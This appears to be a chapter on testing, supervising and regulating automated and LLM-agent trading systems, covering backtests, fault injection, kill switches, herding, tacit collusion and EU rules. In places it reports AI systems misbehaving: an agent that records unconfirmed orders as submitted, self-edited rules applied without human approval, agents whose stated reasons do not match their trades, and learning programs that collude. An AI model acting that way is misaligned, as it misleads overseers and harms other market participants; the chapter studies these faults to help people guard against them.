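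The usual safeguard is to set aside some data and test the final strategy on them once. If the owner dislikes the result, adjusts the strategy and tests again, the reserved data have helped shape the strategy and no longer test it independently. One year of reserved data is also weak evidence, because in that time a worthless strategy has a 16% chance of showing a Sharpe ratio above 1, and a strategy whose true ratio is 1 has the same chance of earning less than cash.

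### Why a language model may know the answers

Suppose an LLM agent in a simulated January 2020 has to choose between an airline and a video-call company. Its training text probably includes years of articles about the pandemic, so it can pick the winner without forecasting skill or memorized share prices. Telling it to ignore everything after January 2020 doesn't remove what it learned.

The cleanest test uses only dates after the model's training data end, as StockBench was intended to do. A test can also hide company names, as in the Chinese share test that Klement discussed. An owner can run the same test with and without names. If returns are much better with the names visible, the model is probably using information about those companies from its training data.

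A clean backtest of an LLM agent uses only data from after the model's training text ends, so test periods are short. With nine months of data, the standard error of the Sharpe ratio is about 1.15, so a worthless system has a 19% chance of scoring above 1. Switching to a newer model may leave even less data, because its training text may cover those nine months. A backtest is therefore much better for checking an LLM agent's behavior, such as whether it obeys its position limits, than for showing that it makes money.

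### Replays and stress tests

A crash replay feeds the system recorded prices, spreads and volumes from events such as the 2010 stock crash or the 2016 fall in sterling. The owner should write down the pass criteria beforehand. For sterling, these could be that the system stops sending orders within ten seconds and keeps leverage within its cap, even if no one responds to the alert. The many trading pauses of August 2015 are a good test of whether the system excludes paused stocks from its calculations.

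Recorded prices don't react to the system's own orders, so a careless replay lets the system sell everything at the last recorded price. The simulation should fill only as many shares as buyers wanted at the time. If there are no records of buy orders, the tester can cut market depth to a fifth of its normal level, roughly what remained in the Treasury market in October 2014. An LLM agent may also recognize a famous crash, so the tester should change the dates, company names and price levels.

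A stress test increases the traffic until something breaks or the system has handled the required load. ESMA says an EU firm's systems should cope with twice the firm's highest volume from the previous six months. ESMA considers this fairly simple to test for messages. For trades, the test has to cover every step from creating an order to processing the trade after execution, so ESMA asks for a reasonable level of assurance.

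Testing at twice the recent peak may not be enough after a quiet half-year. If the busiest day had twice the average volume, the test covers four times the average, which is less than the jump in Treasury trading in October 2014. For a portfolio system that sends few orders, the test should also multiply incoming price updates, because they are the larger load.

### Paper trading and the first real money

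Paper trading is the first test of the system on live data. Zhang (2026), in *AllPath*, describes a personal LLM trading agent that has run on a paper account since August 2026. Six faults appeared during live operation, and Zhang argues that a backtest would have caught none of them.

In one incident, the broker's system reported success for option orders sent while the market was closed, but returned no order number. AllPath recorded the orders as submitted and used up five one-time trading rules on trades that never happened. Zhang found the error by reading the trading journal. In another incident, a piece of outside software went missing, and AllPath tried for two and a half hours to close option positions after it had already sold the related shares.

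A fault-free paper-trading test doesn't rule out frequent serious faults. After 60 trading days without one, the true rate could still be as high as one every 20 days, at 95% confidence. A few months of results are even less informative about profit. Zhang doesn't report AllPath's return because seven and a half weeks was too short to support a conclusion either way.

The system should start live trading with an amount the owner can afford to lose completely, perhaps $100,000 of the planned $10 million. A retail customer could start with a few hundred dollars in the separate account that some brokers provide for agents. The main purpose of this stage is to measure trading costs. If the cost of a single fill typically varies by 10 basis points, 400 fills are enough to estimate the average to within about half a basis point.

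Small orders have almost no price impact, though. In the opening example, buying 2,000 shares with one market order cost 3.7 cents a share above the midpoint. An account one hundredth of the size would buy 20 shares and pay one cent a share above the midpoint. Its owner would badly underestimate the cost of trading at full size.

If the account grows in stages, the owner can find that difference before it becomes expensive. Doubling the account each month takes it from $100,000 to $10 million in seven steps. Before each step, the owner can require that measured costs are close to the estimate, that there are no unexplained differences from the broker's records, and that a recent drill succeeded. A good month's profit shouldn't be enough, because it is mostly luck. After a serious fault, the account should go back at least one step.

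### Testing the alarms, the people and the kill function

A system can pass all six stages even if no one has tested whether its supervision works. Fault injection tests this by deliberately creating faults in a copy of the system to see how the monitor and the person on duty respond.

| Injected fault | What should happen | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| The price feed freezes | The system notices a gap from a second source and pauses | Seconds until the pause |
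| Every order goes out twice | The cumulative limit blocks the extra orders | Value of the extra orders sent |
| The broker accepts an order but returns no number | The system marks it as unconfirmed and checks with the broker | Time until someone knows |
| The monitor crashes | A separate service notices the missing heartbeat | Time until the phone rings |
| The language model stops answering | The limits and kill function still work | Time until all orders are cancelled |

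The tester should vary the size and timing of each fault, because a monitor that detects a feed frozen for ten minutes may miss one frozen for thirty seconds. If the monitor catches all of twenty varied faults, the tester can be 95% confident that its true detection rate is at least 86%. If it catches all of only ten, that lower bound falls to 74%. Both figures apply only to the kinds of fault the tester thought to include.

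Drills have to be unannounced, because otherwise they measure how fast people respond when they are expecting an alert. The average response time is a poor basis for a deadline, since one very slow response may matter more than eight quick ones. After nine comparable drills, there is a one in ten chance that the next response will be slower than all of them.

The kill function needs a test with real orders, because a paper account may cancel them differently. With a stock at $50, the owner could place ten buy orders for one share each at $49. These orders are within the 3% price collar but unlikely to fill immediately, and all ten would cost only $490 if they did. The owner then presses the kill button and checks the broker's records to confirm that all ten were cancelled and no new ones have appeared. The test is worth repeating with the trading software frozen, and again from the backup's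 phone with the backup's login.

ESMA expects firms to test pre-trade controls before deployment, after a major change to any algorithm that contains them, and after an incident or major market change that may have made the controls ineffective. In their September 2026 audit of academic LLM trading designs, Wang and Saxena found that safety controls were largely missing and that four of the seven code releases lacked a component described in the accompanying paper or documentation.

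### What counts as a change

Test results apply only to the version tested. ESMA requires new tests after any material change, which it defines as one that may alter an algorithm's behavior, risk or compliance. Firms must also approve, time-stamp and record each material change. ESMA lists six kinds of change that should make a firm consider retesting. The last column of the table applies them to a portfolio system.

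| Kind of change | ESMA's examples | In a portfolio system |
|---|---|---|
| Decision rules | How the algorithm sets price, timing or quantity | A new prompt or a different risk aversion |
| Execution | Order types, slicing or routing | Four large child orders instead of ten small ones |
| Scope | New instruments, venues or asset classes | Adding options to a stock account |
| Risk controls | Thresholds, kill-switch logic or alert triggers | Raising an alarm from five to six standard deviations |
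| Outside suppliers | New providers, data feeds or access arrangements | A new version of the language model |
| Adaptive parts | Retraining a machine-learning component | Retraining the anomaly detector |

Changes to alert triggers are easy to overlook because the system trades exactly as before. With the fat-tailed returns used earlier, raising the threshold from five to six standard deviations would cut the alarms for large falls from 159 to 93 a year. An owner tired of false alarms would welcome the reduction and might not notice if it included a few real alarms.

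ESMA warns that small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. Suppose a firm retests only when a setting changes by more than 10%, and someone widens a 3% price collar by 9% every month. No single step requires a test, but after a year the collar is 8.4%. Comparing each new setting with the last tested setting would trigger a test in the second month.

This comparison should also cover what the system would do, because several small changes can interact. The owner can keep a fixed set of past days, run the tested and current versions on them, and compare the resulting portfolios. If any position's share of the account differs by more than, say, one percentage point, the system needs a full test.

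The CFA Institute post calls the wider problem "governance drift", in which a system gradually gets more freedom without more oversight. It says firms widen limits to reduce overrides and then never tighten them. Citigroup, for example, raised its price control during the pandemic and left it at 15%.

A small change can also go wrong during installation. After an update, someone should confirm that every machine is running the approved version. This check would have shown that Knight Capital's eighth server was still running old code.

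### Two Sigma's unauthorized changes

Change controls also have to guard against people inside the firm. In January 2025 the investment manager Two Sigma settled SEC charges over how it protected the computer models it relies on. The SEC found that the firm had failed to respond reasonably to known vulnerabilities and lacked reasonable policies for its models. Sanjay Wadhwa, then the agency's acting enforcement director, criticized the firm for "doing nothing for years."

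The SEC later alleged in *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025) that Jian Wu, a Two Sigma employee, secretly changed at least fourteen models between November 2021 and August 2023. Two Sigma thought these models produced unique forecasts, but according to the SEC, the changes made them effectively copy other models and earned Wu millions of dollars in extra pay. He also faces criminal charges, and these remain allegations.

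A copied forecast can do damage even if it is accurate. If ten models have equal weight and one is secretly changed to duplicate another, the copied forecast gets 20% of the weight instead of 10%, and the portfolio's bet on it is larger than anyone approved. According to the SEC, the changes caused Two Sigma to trade in amounts and concentrations it had not intended.

The changes cost certain clients at least $165 million, which Two Sigma repaid. According to the CFA Institute post, the settlement cost the firm another $90 million and the unauthorized changes went on for nearly four years, but the dates in the complaint cover only 21 months.

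Order limits probably wouldn't have caught this, because each trade could have been a normal size. The firm needed to stop developers from changing their live models on their own. It could also have compared the running code with the approved copy every day, and measured how closely each model's forecasts matched those of the others. Firms should question any model whose forecasts suddenly start to track another's, whoever built it.

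### AllPath, an agent that edits its own rules

A system that revises its own strategy can produce changes faster than its owner can test them. In AllPath, for example, a language model reviews each day after the market closes. It can propose changes to a strategy's reasoning and rules, but it can't change who has to approve trades or whether a strategy is active. During the day, ordinary code compares the trading rules with live prices every 15 to 60 minutes.

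Code checks each proposal before it takes effect. The current strategy file must still match the one the model started from, the version number must increase, and only the reasoning and rules may change. These checks prevent accidental overwriting and stop the model from giving itself more authority, but they don't test whether a new rule is sensible.

Zhang, who is AllPath's only operator, first approved each nightly revision personally and then let the system apply them alone.

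| | 11 to 27 August | 27 August to 2 October |
|---|---|---|
| Human approval of nightly revisions | Yes | No |
| Nightly revisions proposed | 6 | 56 |
| Vetoed by Zhang | 2 | None |
| Rejected by code checks | None | None |
| Time from proposal to decision | Median 8.8 hours | About two minutes |

Throughout both periods, Zhang still had to approve changes proposed through AllPath's chat. Of the 56 automatic revisions, 32 were on the paper account and 24 were on a separate ledger that mirrors Zhang's real holdings but sends no orders.

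Both vetoes concerned semiconductor shares. Prices had risen, so AllPath's plans to buy after a dip were no longer likely to trigger, and it proposed buying near the current price. Zhang thought the rally was part of a cycle and preferred to wait. The proposals were valid and internally consistent, so no code check could have settled the disagreement. Zhang may have been wrong, so the vetoes don't prove that the proposals were mistakes.

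The nightly review was also useful. Its first approved revision fixed a 12% position cap that had been written as 12, although the system expressed weights as decimals. No position could reach 12, so the cap did nothing. Zhang says a backtest couldn't have found this error, but a simple test would have caught it by giving the rule a 15% position and checking whether it blocked the next purchase.

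Approval took from 11 minutes to 80.7 hours, and the longest wait ran over a weekend. Such delays are acceptable for a strategy meant to last months but work less well for single orders. AllPath recorded in its memory that prices had moved past their triggers during waits of about 20 to 120 minutes. In one case it recorded, Micron shares that should have sold above $1,050 sold at $1,038.

The changes didn't need prior approval, and Zhang reviewed them much later. The automatic revisions added 19 rules, and Zhang removed 11 of them after a median of eight days. Four of the 11 were the same options rule, which AllPath had added to four strategies on one night. Zhang points out that removing a rule doesn't prove it was bad. Still, on a real account those rules could have guided trades for a week before anyone objected. An owner could make every rule an agent adds expire after a few days unless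 a person renews it.

The two periods can't show which policy is safer because they came one after the other, in different markets, and six proposals are too few to establish a veto rate. Zhang is both the operator and the paper's first author, explained the vetoes from memory, and had no money at risk. The system was supposed to return to human approval after a large drawdown, but that breaker never tripped, so it has not had a real test.

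AllPath's most worrying fault, which was unrelated to its revisions, was that all four live strategies sat in draft status for days while the monitoring software checked only active ones. Their stop-losses weren't working, but every screen looked normal. Zhang found the problem by hand and added a permanent "not monitored" label. A daily test could catch the same fault by comparing the broker's list of holdings with the list of positions being monitored, and calling someone if they differ.

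## Judging whether many systems will make the same trade

Testing one system at a time can't show what happens when many similar systems trade together. A backtest assumes that other traders behave as they did in the past. If other funds own the same stocks and follow the same risk rule, they will sell at the same time, and the price will fall much further than any one fund's test predicted.

### Ten funds with one rule

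Suppose ten funds each hold $100 million of the same stocks and keep their risk constant, so a fund halves its holding when its volatility estimate doubles. They all estimate daily volatility with the formula used earlier for anomaly detection, which gives the latest squared return 6% of the weight. Selling $50 million of these stocks in a day lowers the price by 1%. After a period of 1% daily volatility, bad news lowers the price by 3%, which raises the estimate to 1.22%.

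If only one fund follows the rule, it sells $17.8 million the next day and the price falls another 0.36%. The estimate then starts to fall, and the selling stops. If all ten follow it, the selling continues for three days.

| Day after the news | Volatility estimate | Each fund sells | All ten sell | Further price fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.22% | $17.8 million | $178 million | 3.6% |
| 2 | 1.47% | $14.0 million | $140 million | 2.8% |
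| 3 | 1.58% | $4.9 million | $49 million | 1.0% |
| 4 | 1.55% | Nothing | Nothing | None |

The funds' sales lower the price by about 7.3 percentage points, more than twice as much as the news does. Each day's fall raises the volatility estimate, which triggers the next day's sales. The example leaves out other investors, who might buy, and lenders, who might force the funds to sell more.

The further fall depends heavily on liquidity. If it took $100 million of sales to lower the price by 1%, the further fall would be only about 2%. Doubling liquidity cuts that fall by more than two thirds because a smaller first fall barely raises the estimate, so there is almost no second round of selling. But liquidity tends to shrink when volatility rises.

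Funds can also end up with the same trades because they use the same data or the same model. On DXAP, the second of DXRG's two platforms, agents could trade about a hundred assets, but their screens listed only nine, drawn from the day's biggest movers and most traded assets. Barton and colleagues found that 46.5% of new positions were in those nine, compared with the 8.9% expected if the agents had picked at random.

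### August 2007

In the second week of August 2007, some of the most consistently profitable quantitative hedge funds lost large sums. Most were market-neutral, meaning they owned some stocks and had sold short about the same value of others, so a move in the whole market should hardly have affected them.

Khandani and Lo had no access to the funds' records, so in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (2007) they simulated a simple strategy of the same type. Each day it bought stocks that had done worse than average the day before and sold short those that had done better. They also calculated its returns with leverage of eight, meaning $4 of stocks owned and $4 sold short for every dollar of capital.

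| Date in 2007 | Basic strategy | With leverage of eight | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 7 August | −1.16% | −4.64% | +0.62% |
| Wednesday 8 August | −2.83% | −11.33% | +1.44% |
| Thursday 9 August | −2.86% | −11.43% | −2.95% |
| Friday 10 August | +5.92% | +23.67% | +0.04% |

With leverage of eight, a fund that held its positions through Friday would have lost about 7% over the four days, while one that closed them on Thursday evening would have lost 25%. The press reported that real funds had lost between 5% and 30% so far that month. Goldman Sachs's chief financial officer spoke of "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row", which means that the estimate of the standard deviation was wrong.

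Khandani and Lo think a large fund or a bank's trading desk had to raise cash or cut risk quickly, perhaps because of losses on mortgages, and closed its stock portfolio because stocks were easy to sell. Its sales lowered the prices of stocks that similar funds owned, and its purchases to close short positions raised the prices of stocks that those funds had sold short. The other funds lost money on both sides and cut their own positions, some by choice and some because they had reached their lenders' limits. Khandani and Lo call these cuts "both prudent and, unfortunately, disastrous". Once the selling stopped, prices rebounded.

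The funds had similar portfolios because they searched the same historical data for patterns, and many used the same commercial risk software. They had also become more fragile. As money flowed into such strategies, the simulated strategy's average daily return fell from 0.57% in 1998 to 0.13% in 2007. A fund would have needed to raise its leverage from 2:1 to nearly 9:1 to match its 1998 return. The same strategy showed no sign of stress in August 1998, when the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management was collapsing.

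In a follow-up paper, Khandani and Lo (2008) used records of individual trades and found signs that funds had begun to close positions in July. They date the main wave to the morning of Monday, 6 August, and think market makers made things worse by pulling back from 8 August onward. Both papers rely on indirect evidence, and Khandani and Lo call their explanations tentative. In 2007 they wrote that some people in the industry already knew what had happened, but a year later they thought that even the people directly involved might not have seen the whole picture.

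A person alerted that Tuesday would have found accurate prices, working software and a rising market. The best clue would have been a large loss on a market-neutral portfolio with no news about its stocks. There was plenty of time to respond, unlike in the 2010 crash. But the obvious response was to cut risk, and the funds lost so much because they all did that at once.

### What DXRG's agents did together

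DXRG's first platform, DX Terminal Pro, ran thousands of agents on a single language model. On 1 March 2026, 1,544 of its 3,454 active vaults (45%) bought the memecoin FEET within an hour, at a peak rate of 441 purchases a minute. Only 82 of the 908 launch-day buyers still held it when the researchers checked, and 89% of those held it at a loss.

The owners could all write their own strategies, so this is good evidence that different instructions don't guarantee different trades. It is weaker evidence that the shared model caused the similar trades, because the agents also had the same market data and only twelve tokens to choose from. A crowd of human traders might have rushed to buy FEET too.

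Barton and colleagues also count 3,878 sell cascades in 21 days, defined as ten or more vaults selling within ten minutes. That threshold is low for a platform that handled about 300,000 trades in total, or roughly a hundred every ten minutes, so many of the cascades may have been ordinary trading. One cascade of 438 sales of a single token, with a median gap of 9.5 seconds between sales, is more convincing. At that pace, an owner who took three minutes to respond would have had about nineteen sales ahead of theirs.

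The vaults' portfolios also became more alike. The researchers measured this with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of tokens two portfolios share by the number that appear in at least one of them. The average rose from 0.304 early on to 0.473 by the end. Part of that rise may have occurred because the platform periodically eliminated the weakest token, leaving the vaults fewer to choose from. If every vault held six tokens picked at random, the index would average about 0.33 with twelve tokens available and 0.5 with nine.

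### Do language models copy the crowd?

Hansen and Lee (2026), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, tested whether language models herd, that is, ignore their own information and follow other traders. Both work for the Federal Reserve System, though the views are their own. They repeated a 2009 experiment with 32 financial professionals, replacing the people with four language models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.

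The traders deal in an asset that starts at a price of 50 and may turn out to be worth 0 or 100. Each gets a private signal that is right 70% of the time and can see what earlier traders did. In the version where traders know the value has changed, the models followed their signals in 61% of decisions and the professionals in 46%. In the version where it may not have changed, the figures were 97% and 51%. The models never herded in either version, while the professionals did in about 5% to 6% of decisions.

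The models avoided herding partly by ignoring useful information. In one round, four of the six earlier traders had bought, one had sold, and the price was 62. Claude 3.7 used only its own signal, valuing the asset at 70 if the signal was good and 30 if it was bad. Given the earlier trades, the correct values were 96 and 83, both above the price, so buying was correct either way. When told how to maximize their profit, the models followed the crowd in 47% of decisions. A trading firm would probably give its agents similar guidance.

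The experiment also can't detect model monoculture, a problem that DXRG's agents may have had. Agents that run on the same model and read the same news can make the same trade without reacting to one another. Hansen and Lee gave each trader a separate signal, so the traders always knew somewhat different things. The paper leaves model monoculture to future research.

Newer experiments are less reassuring. Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, put six agents in a simulated market and had them forecast the price for fifty rounds. The price depends directly on their forecasts:

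price = (average forecast for the next round + 3) / 1.05

The 3 is the asset's average dividend and 1.05 reflects an interest rate of 5%. If everyone forecasts 60, the price is 60, which is what the dividends are worth. If everyone forecasts 100, the price is 98, so a shared forecast far above the dividends' worth still turns out to be nearly right.

The researchers tested fifteen models. With some, prices settled near 60, while others produced bubbles, defined as a price above 300 for at least three rounds. Using several models does not guarantee stability. When different models traded together, identical setups sometimes stayed calm and sometimes produced repeated bubbles, even when only a minority of the agents tended to form bubbles on their own. Some advanced models valued the asset sensibly among themselves but began to follow trends when others did, which could earn them more and also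 make prices more volatile.

*Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) traces bubbles in a simulated auction market to the behavior of individual agents. The agents predicted that recent price trends would continue and showed the disposition effect, a tendency to sell winners too early and keep losers too long.

Simulations can show that something is possible, and they let researchers rerun a market with one thing changed, which can't be done with a real one. But an owner can't use them to predict how often crashes will happen or how large they will be, because the simulation's design partly determines the result. Saxena and colleagues use a price formula that turns optimism into higher prices, and they include no outside investors to bet against a bubble. Hansen and Lee's design has the opposite effect because it gives traders separate signals, which keeps their information varied. Real markets fall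 somewhere between these two designs.

### Collusion without an agreement

Similar systems can also cause harm in calm markets by learning to compete less. Economists call this tacit collusion when the competitors have not explicitly agreed to it.

Suppose two traders both know that a stock is worth $10 more than its price, and every 1,000 shares they buy raises the price by $1. If they compete, each buys about 3,330 shares and earns about $11,100. If both hold back and buy 2,500, each earns $12,500, and the price rises by $5 instead of $6.67. Other investors then trade at a price further from the stock's true value. Neither trader can fully rely on the other's restraint, because one who secretly buys 3,750 shares earns about $14,100, while the other's profit drops to about $9,400.

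Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, studied whether learning algorithms find such restraint on their own. Yang (2025), who discussed the paper at a workshop, describes the setup as a repeated version of a trading model that Kyle published in 1985. In Kyle's model, informed traders send orders alongside people who trade for unrelated reasons, and the price responds to the total. The informed traders in the simulation are Q-learning programs, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each keeps a score for every order size in every situation and updates it after trading:

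new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × (profit + ρ × best score in the next situation)

α sets how fast the program learns, and ρ how much it cares about future profit. The programs can't send each other messages, and nobody tells them to cooperate. They still learned to earn more than they would have under competition, and prices reflected their information less well.

An earlier version, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2023), names two mechanisms, the threat of punishment and biased learning. With punishment, the programs hold back as long as the price moves as expected. In the example above, a rise of $6.25 instead of $5 suggests that someone bought too much, and the programs respond by trading aggressively for a while, which makes cheating unprofitable.

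A program that loses money on a large order through bad luck lowers its score for large orders and may stop placing them, so it never discovers that they are profitable on average. If all the programs learn in the same biased way, they all become too cautious, even without punishment.

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that there can be no collusion without agreement or intent. That matters for deciding whether anyone broke the law, but investors on the other side of the trades get worse prices whether or not the trading counts as collusion.

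A stronger objection is that real markets are noisier and open to newcomers. If unrelated orders routinely move the price by $3, an extra $1.25 is poor evidence of cheating, so punishment stops working. A third trader who saw the two holding back could buy 2,500 shares and earn $6,250, half of what each of them had been making. Noise is less of an obstacle to collusion that comes from biased learning, because it produces the bad luck that causes the bias. New entrants could erode both kinds of collusion, unless they use the same learning method.

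The results also describe programs that have finished learning, and real markets may change before that happens. Dou and colleagues list the paper as under revision for the *American Economic Review* as of July 2025. The paper is good evidence that collusion of this kind is possible, but it doesn't show that it is happening. Q-learning programs work very differently from LLM agents.

### What financial authorities have warned about

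Official bodies have raised several of these risks, mostly as concerns about the future. Hansen and Lee cite three of them:

- The International Monetary Fund's 2024 *Global Financial Stability Report*, which they cite for herding as one of the most frequently named risks of generative AI in capital markets.
- The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, on model monoculture in 2024.
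- The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, on market concentration as a source of correlated trading in 2025.

Gong adds that the FSB, the OECD and the Bank for International Settlements have pointed to dependence on outside suppliers and to models that behave alike. Treasury & Risk's *AI's Speed Presents Risks to Financial Markets* (2025) quotes Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, warning of "herding behavior and the concentration of risk". Barr built the speech, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), around two hypothetical scenarios.

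All of these warnings predate the retail launches of spring 2026. Hansen and Lee point out that it is too early to see market-wide effects of generative AI in real data. The concern about concentration has the most direct support so far, but only from one small platform, DXAP, where 86 of the 91 active agents ran on the same Qwen model on 22 July 2026. The concern that such agents will set off a market-wide crash is based on the events of August 2007, simulations and plausible reasoning.

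### What one firm can check

A firm usually can't see what its competitors hold, but it can estimate how ordinary its own strategy is. It can again use Khandani and Lo's method, simulating a textbook version of the strategy and comparing the daily returns with its own. If the correlation is 0.8, the textbook version accounts for 64% of the variation in the firm's returns, and many other funds are probably exposed to the same moves. Another warning sign is that the strategy's returns are falling and the firm is using more leverage to make up for it.

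The firm can measure overlap directly by giving the same mandate to several other models and comparing the portfolios they choose. The Jaccard index ignores position sizes, so it also helps to add up the smaller of the two weights for each stock. If one portfolio has 60% in stock A and 40% in stock B, and the other has 10% and 90%, the Jaccard index is 1, but the weights overlap by only 50%.

Next comes the time needed to sell:

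days to exit = position / (daily trading volume × the share of volume the firm can be)

A $15 million position in a stock that trades $50 million a day takes three days to sell at 10% of daily volume. If ten funds each hold that position and must share the 10%, they need thirty days to sell. A $10 million account spread over fifty large stocks can be sold within minutes, but its owner still loses money if larger funds sell first.

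When many agents depend on one model provider, an outage can leave them all unable to respond at once, and an update can change how they all trade from one day to the next. The firm can rerun past decisions on a second provider's model and record how often the two models agree. Frequent agreement would mean that the second model adds little variety. The second model needn't make worse decisions, since Barton and colleagues found no measurable difference in decision quality among three models across 416 replayed situations.

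Staggering the response can help a lot if enough firms do it. If each of the ten funds in the first example closed only a fifth of the gap to its target each day, the price would fall a further 1.7% or so instead of 7.3%, because volatility would have time to settle before most of the selling happened.

A fund benefits much less from slowing its sales if it is the only one to do so. After the first day it would hold about $14 million more stock than each of the others, and would lose roughly $300,000 more on that stock the next day as they kept selling. It would come out ahead only if prices rebounded, as they did in August 2007. Slow selling therefore suits an account with little leverage that is cutting risk voluntarily, but limits that prevent a liquidation must still take effect at once.

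The firm can replay the losses of 7 to 9 August 2007 to find out how much leverage it can use without being forced to sell. With leverage of two, the simulated strategy lost about 7% over those three days, which a fund could survive without selling anything. With leverage of eight, it lost a quarter of its capital, and a lender may force a fund to sell after a loss that large.

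## Rules for firms that trade by algorithm

The limits, tests and drills described so far are optional for a private investor, but many are legally required for a firm. The EU, the UK, the US and India all let a system send orders without a person approving each one, but they require different kinds of oversight. EU and UK firms must have staff who monitor trading as it happens, though it is debatable how far those staff can rely on alerts. US rules rely more on automatic checks at the broker, and India's framework for retail investors focuses on making every algorithm traceable.

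### What counts as algorithmic trading in the EU

Article 17 of MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment firms and trading venues, covers algorithmic trading. A firm must have controls that keep its systems resilient, apply trading limits, stop erroneous orders and prevent the systems from disrupting the market. It must also test and monitor the systems and tell its national regulator that it trades by algorithm. The regulator can ask about the firm's strategies, limits and tests at any time. A later amendment, included in the text published by Better Regulation, requires the systems' resilience and capacity to comply with the Digital Operational Resilience Act, the EU's 2022 law on financial firms' technology.

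Under MiFID II, trading is algorithmic if a computer sets at least one parameter of an order with "limited or no human intervention". In its February 2026 briefing, ESMA says this can include trading in which a trader authorizes every order, because software still set the price, quantity or timing.

| What the software does | Algorithmic trading? |
|---|---|
| Suggests a stock; a trader then sets and sends the order by hand | No |
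| Chooses only which exchange receives a finished order | No |
| Slices a trader's order into child orders | Yes |
| Decides when to rebalance a portfolio and sends the orders | Yes |
| Drafts a complete order for a trader to approve | Yes |

A European firm therefore can't avoid the rules by adding an approval button. If a trader clicked "OK" on each of the 500 child orders that the system in the opening example could send in a day, the firm would still need every control required for a fully autonomous system.

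The rules apply to investment firms and some other members of trading venues, not to retail customers. If one market participant's algorithm initiates an order and another firm executes it, ESMA treats the executing firm as trading by algorithm. ESMA's example involves two firms, so it is less clear who is responsible when a retail customer's LLM agent sends orders through a broker. But ESMA adds that if only one party is an investment firm, that party is responsible, which suggests it would be the broker.

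The rules are clearer for direct electronic access, in which a client sends orders to an exchange under a firm's trading code. The firm must apply its own pre-trade controls, even if the client has its own, and keep sole authority over their settings. MiFID II prohibits direct electronic access without such controls.

### What an EU firm must have in place

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), usually called RTS 6, sets out the detailed duties. Its first chapter, *General organisational requirements*, requires clear lines of accountability, enough skilled staff, and compliance staff with at least a general understanding of how the algorithms work.

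Before launch, someone chosen by senior management has to authorize the algorithm. The firm must test it in an environment separate from live trading, and check that it doesn't behave in unintended ways and that it keeps working in stressed markets. The firm must also limit the algorithm's orders and positions, and the number of instruments it trades and venues it uses. The staged growth described earlier would be one way to set these limits.

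Under Article 12, the firm's kill function must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its open orders on any or all venues. The firm must also know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is behind each order. Without that information, it might have to cancel every strategy's orders to stop one faulty strategy. Compliance staff must be able to reach someone with access to the kill function at all times, or have access themselves.

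Article 15 contains the pre-trade controls discussed earlier. A firm can send a blocked order only in exceptional circumstances and for a specific trade. Its risk management function must verify the order, and a designated person must authorize it. If a $5 million cap blocks the $47 million sale from the earlier portfolio example, releasing it may take at least two people, even though the system normally trades without human approval.

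The firm reviews its algorithms, governance and emergency plans once a year. The risk management function writes a validation report, internal audit checks it if the firm has one, and senior management approves it. ESMA expects the firm to go through RTS 6 article by article in this review and state whether it complies with each one.

### Whether staff may wait for an alert

Article 16 bears most directly on supervision by exception. During the hours it sends orders, a firm must monitor all its algorithmic trading in real time, including clients' trading under its code. Both the trader in charge of the algorithm and either the risk management function or an independent risk control function must do this monitoring. The monitoring systems must raise alerts within five seconds of a relevant event. Regulators and trading venues must be able to reach the monitoring staff at all times, and the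 firm must periodically test its contact procedures.

On a strict reading, a trader who does other work until an alert arrives is breaking this rule, because the trader and the risk function must do the monitoring and the alerts are only "to assist staff". Article 13, on market manipulation, supports this reading because it requires an automated surveillance system that generates alerts for staff to investigate. The drafters could have assigned real-time monitoring to software in the same way if they had wanted to. ESMA also says that real-time monitoring should include the alerts from pre-trade controls, which implies that it involves more than those alerts.

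The more permissive reading is based on the speed of algorithmic trading. Nobody could have followed Citigroup's 600 orders a second on a screen, so software has to do most of the monitoring. The preamble to *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (RTS 6) describes alerts as following real-time monitoring, which makes sense only if systems do at least part of that monitoring. Staff then have to act as soon as possible, given "a reasonable level of efficiency and expenditure". The regulation also requires risk and compliance staff to have the skills to follow up on automatic alerts, and ESMA accepts that the resources a firm uses to monitor alerts may depend on how it trades.

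ESMA's briefing restates the duty but doesn't settle which reading is correct. The permissive reading seems right that people can monitor through software, which can compare prices, orders and positions far better than a person can. But the strict reading also seems right that the trader and the risk function both need to be on duty while the system sends orders.

| Arrangement during trading hours | Strict reading | Permissive reading |
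|---|---|---|
| Trader and independent risk officer follow the trading on screens, helped by alerts | Allowed | Allowed |
| Both are on duty at their desks and do other work until an alert arrives | Not allowed | Probably allowed |
| Both are elsewhere and carry a phone | Not allowed | Doubtful, even if they answer quickly |
| The trader alone is on call | Not allowed | Not allowed, because nobody independent is monitoring |

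A firm that adopted the retail arrangement described in the opening section, in which one person runs the system and receives its alerts, would therefore fail on either reading. A small firm can hire an outside company as its independent risk function, provided that company doesn't report to the trader and can challenge them. ESMA says the head of the trading desk isn't independent enough, and an IT department lacks the powers and tools to challenge a trader.

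Keeping two people on duty is expensive for a small portfolio. At $60 per person per hour, covering a European exchange day of eight and a half hours costs about $255,000 over 250 trading days, or 2.6% a year of a $10 million portfolio. If the same two people can supervise fifty such portfolios, the cost falls to 0.05% of each, but they also receive fifty times as many alarms.

Article 16 of RTS 6 requires the alert within five seconds but sets no numerical deadline for staff to respond, only that they do so in a "timely manner". The owner of the faulty system in the earlier example would have met the five-second limit and still built up $22.2 million of exposure.

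### AI in ESMA's briefing

ESMA published the briefing on 26 February 2026 to help national regulators supervise algorithmic trading consistently. It is not binding, and firms that depart from it don't have to explain why. However, the duties it interprets are binding, and a regulator can use the briefing as a checklist in an inspection.

Neither MiFID II nor RTS 6 specifically addresses AI, but ESMA expects national regulators to check how firms take it into account in their annual self-assessments. ESMA also says that algorithms should be explainable and that firms must be able to explain how AI affects the algorithms' decisions. An LLM agent's written reasons may not be enough to meet this requirement, since DXAP's agents often didn't act on the reasons they gave.

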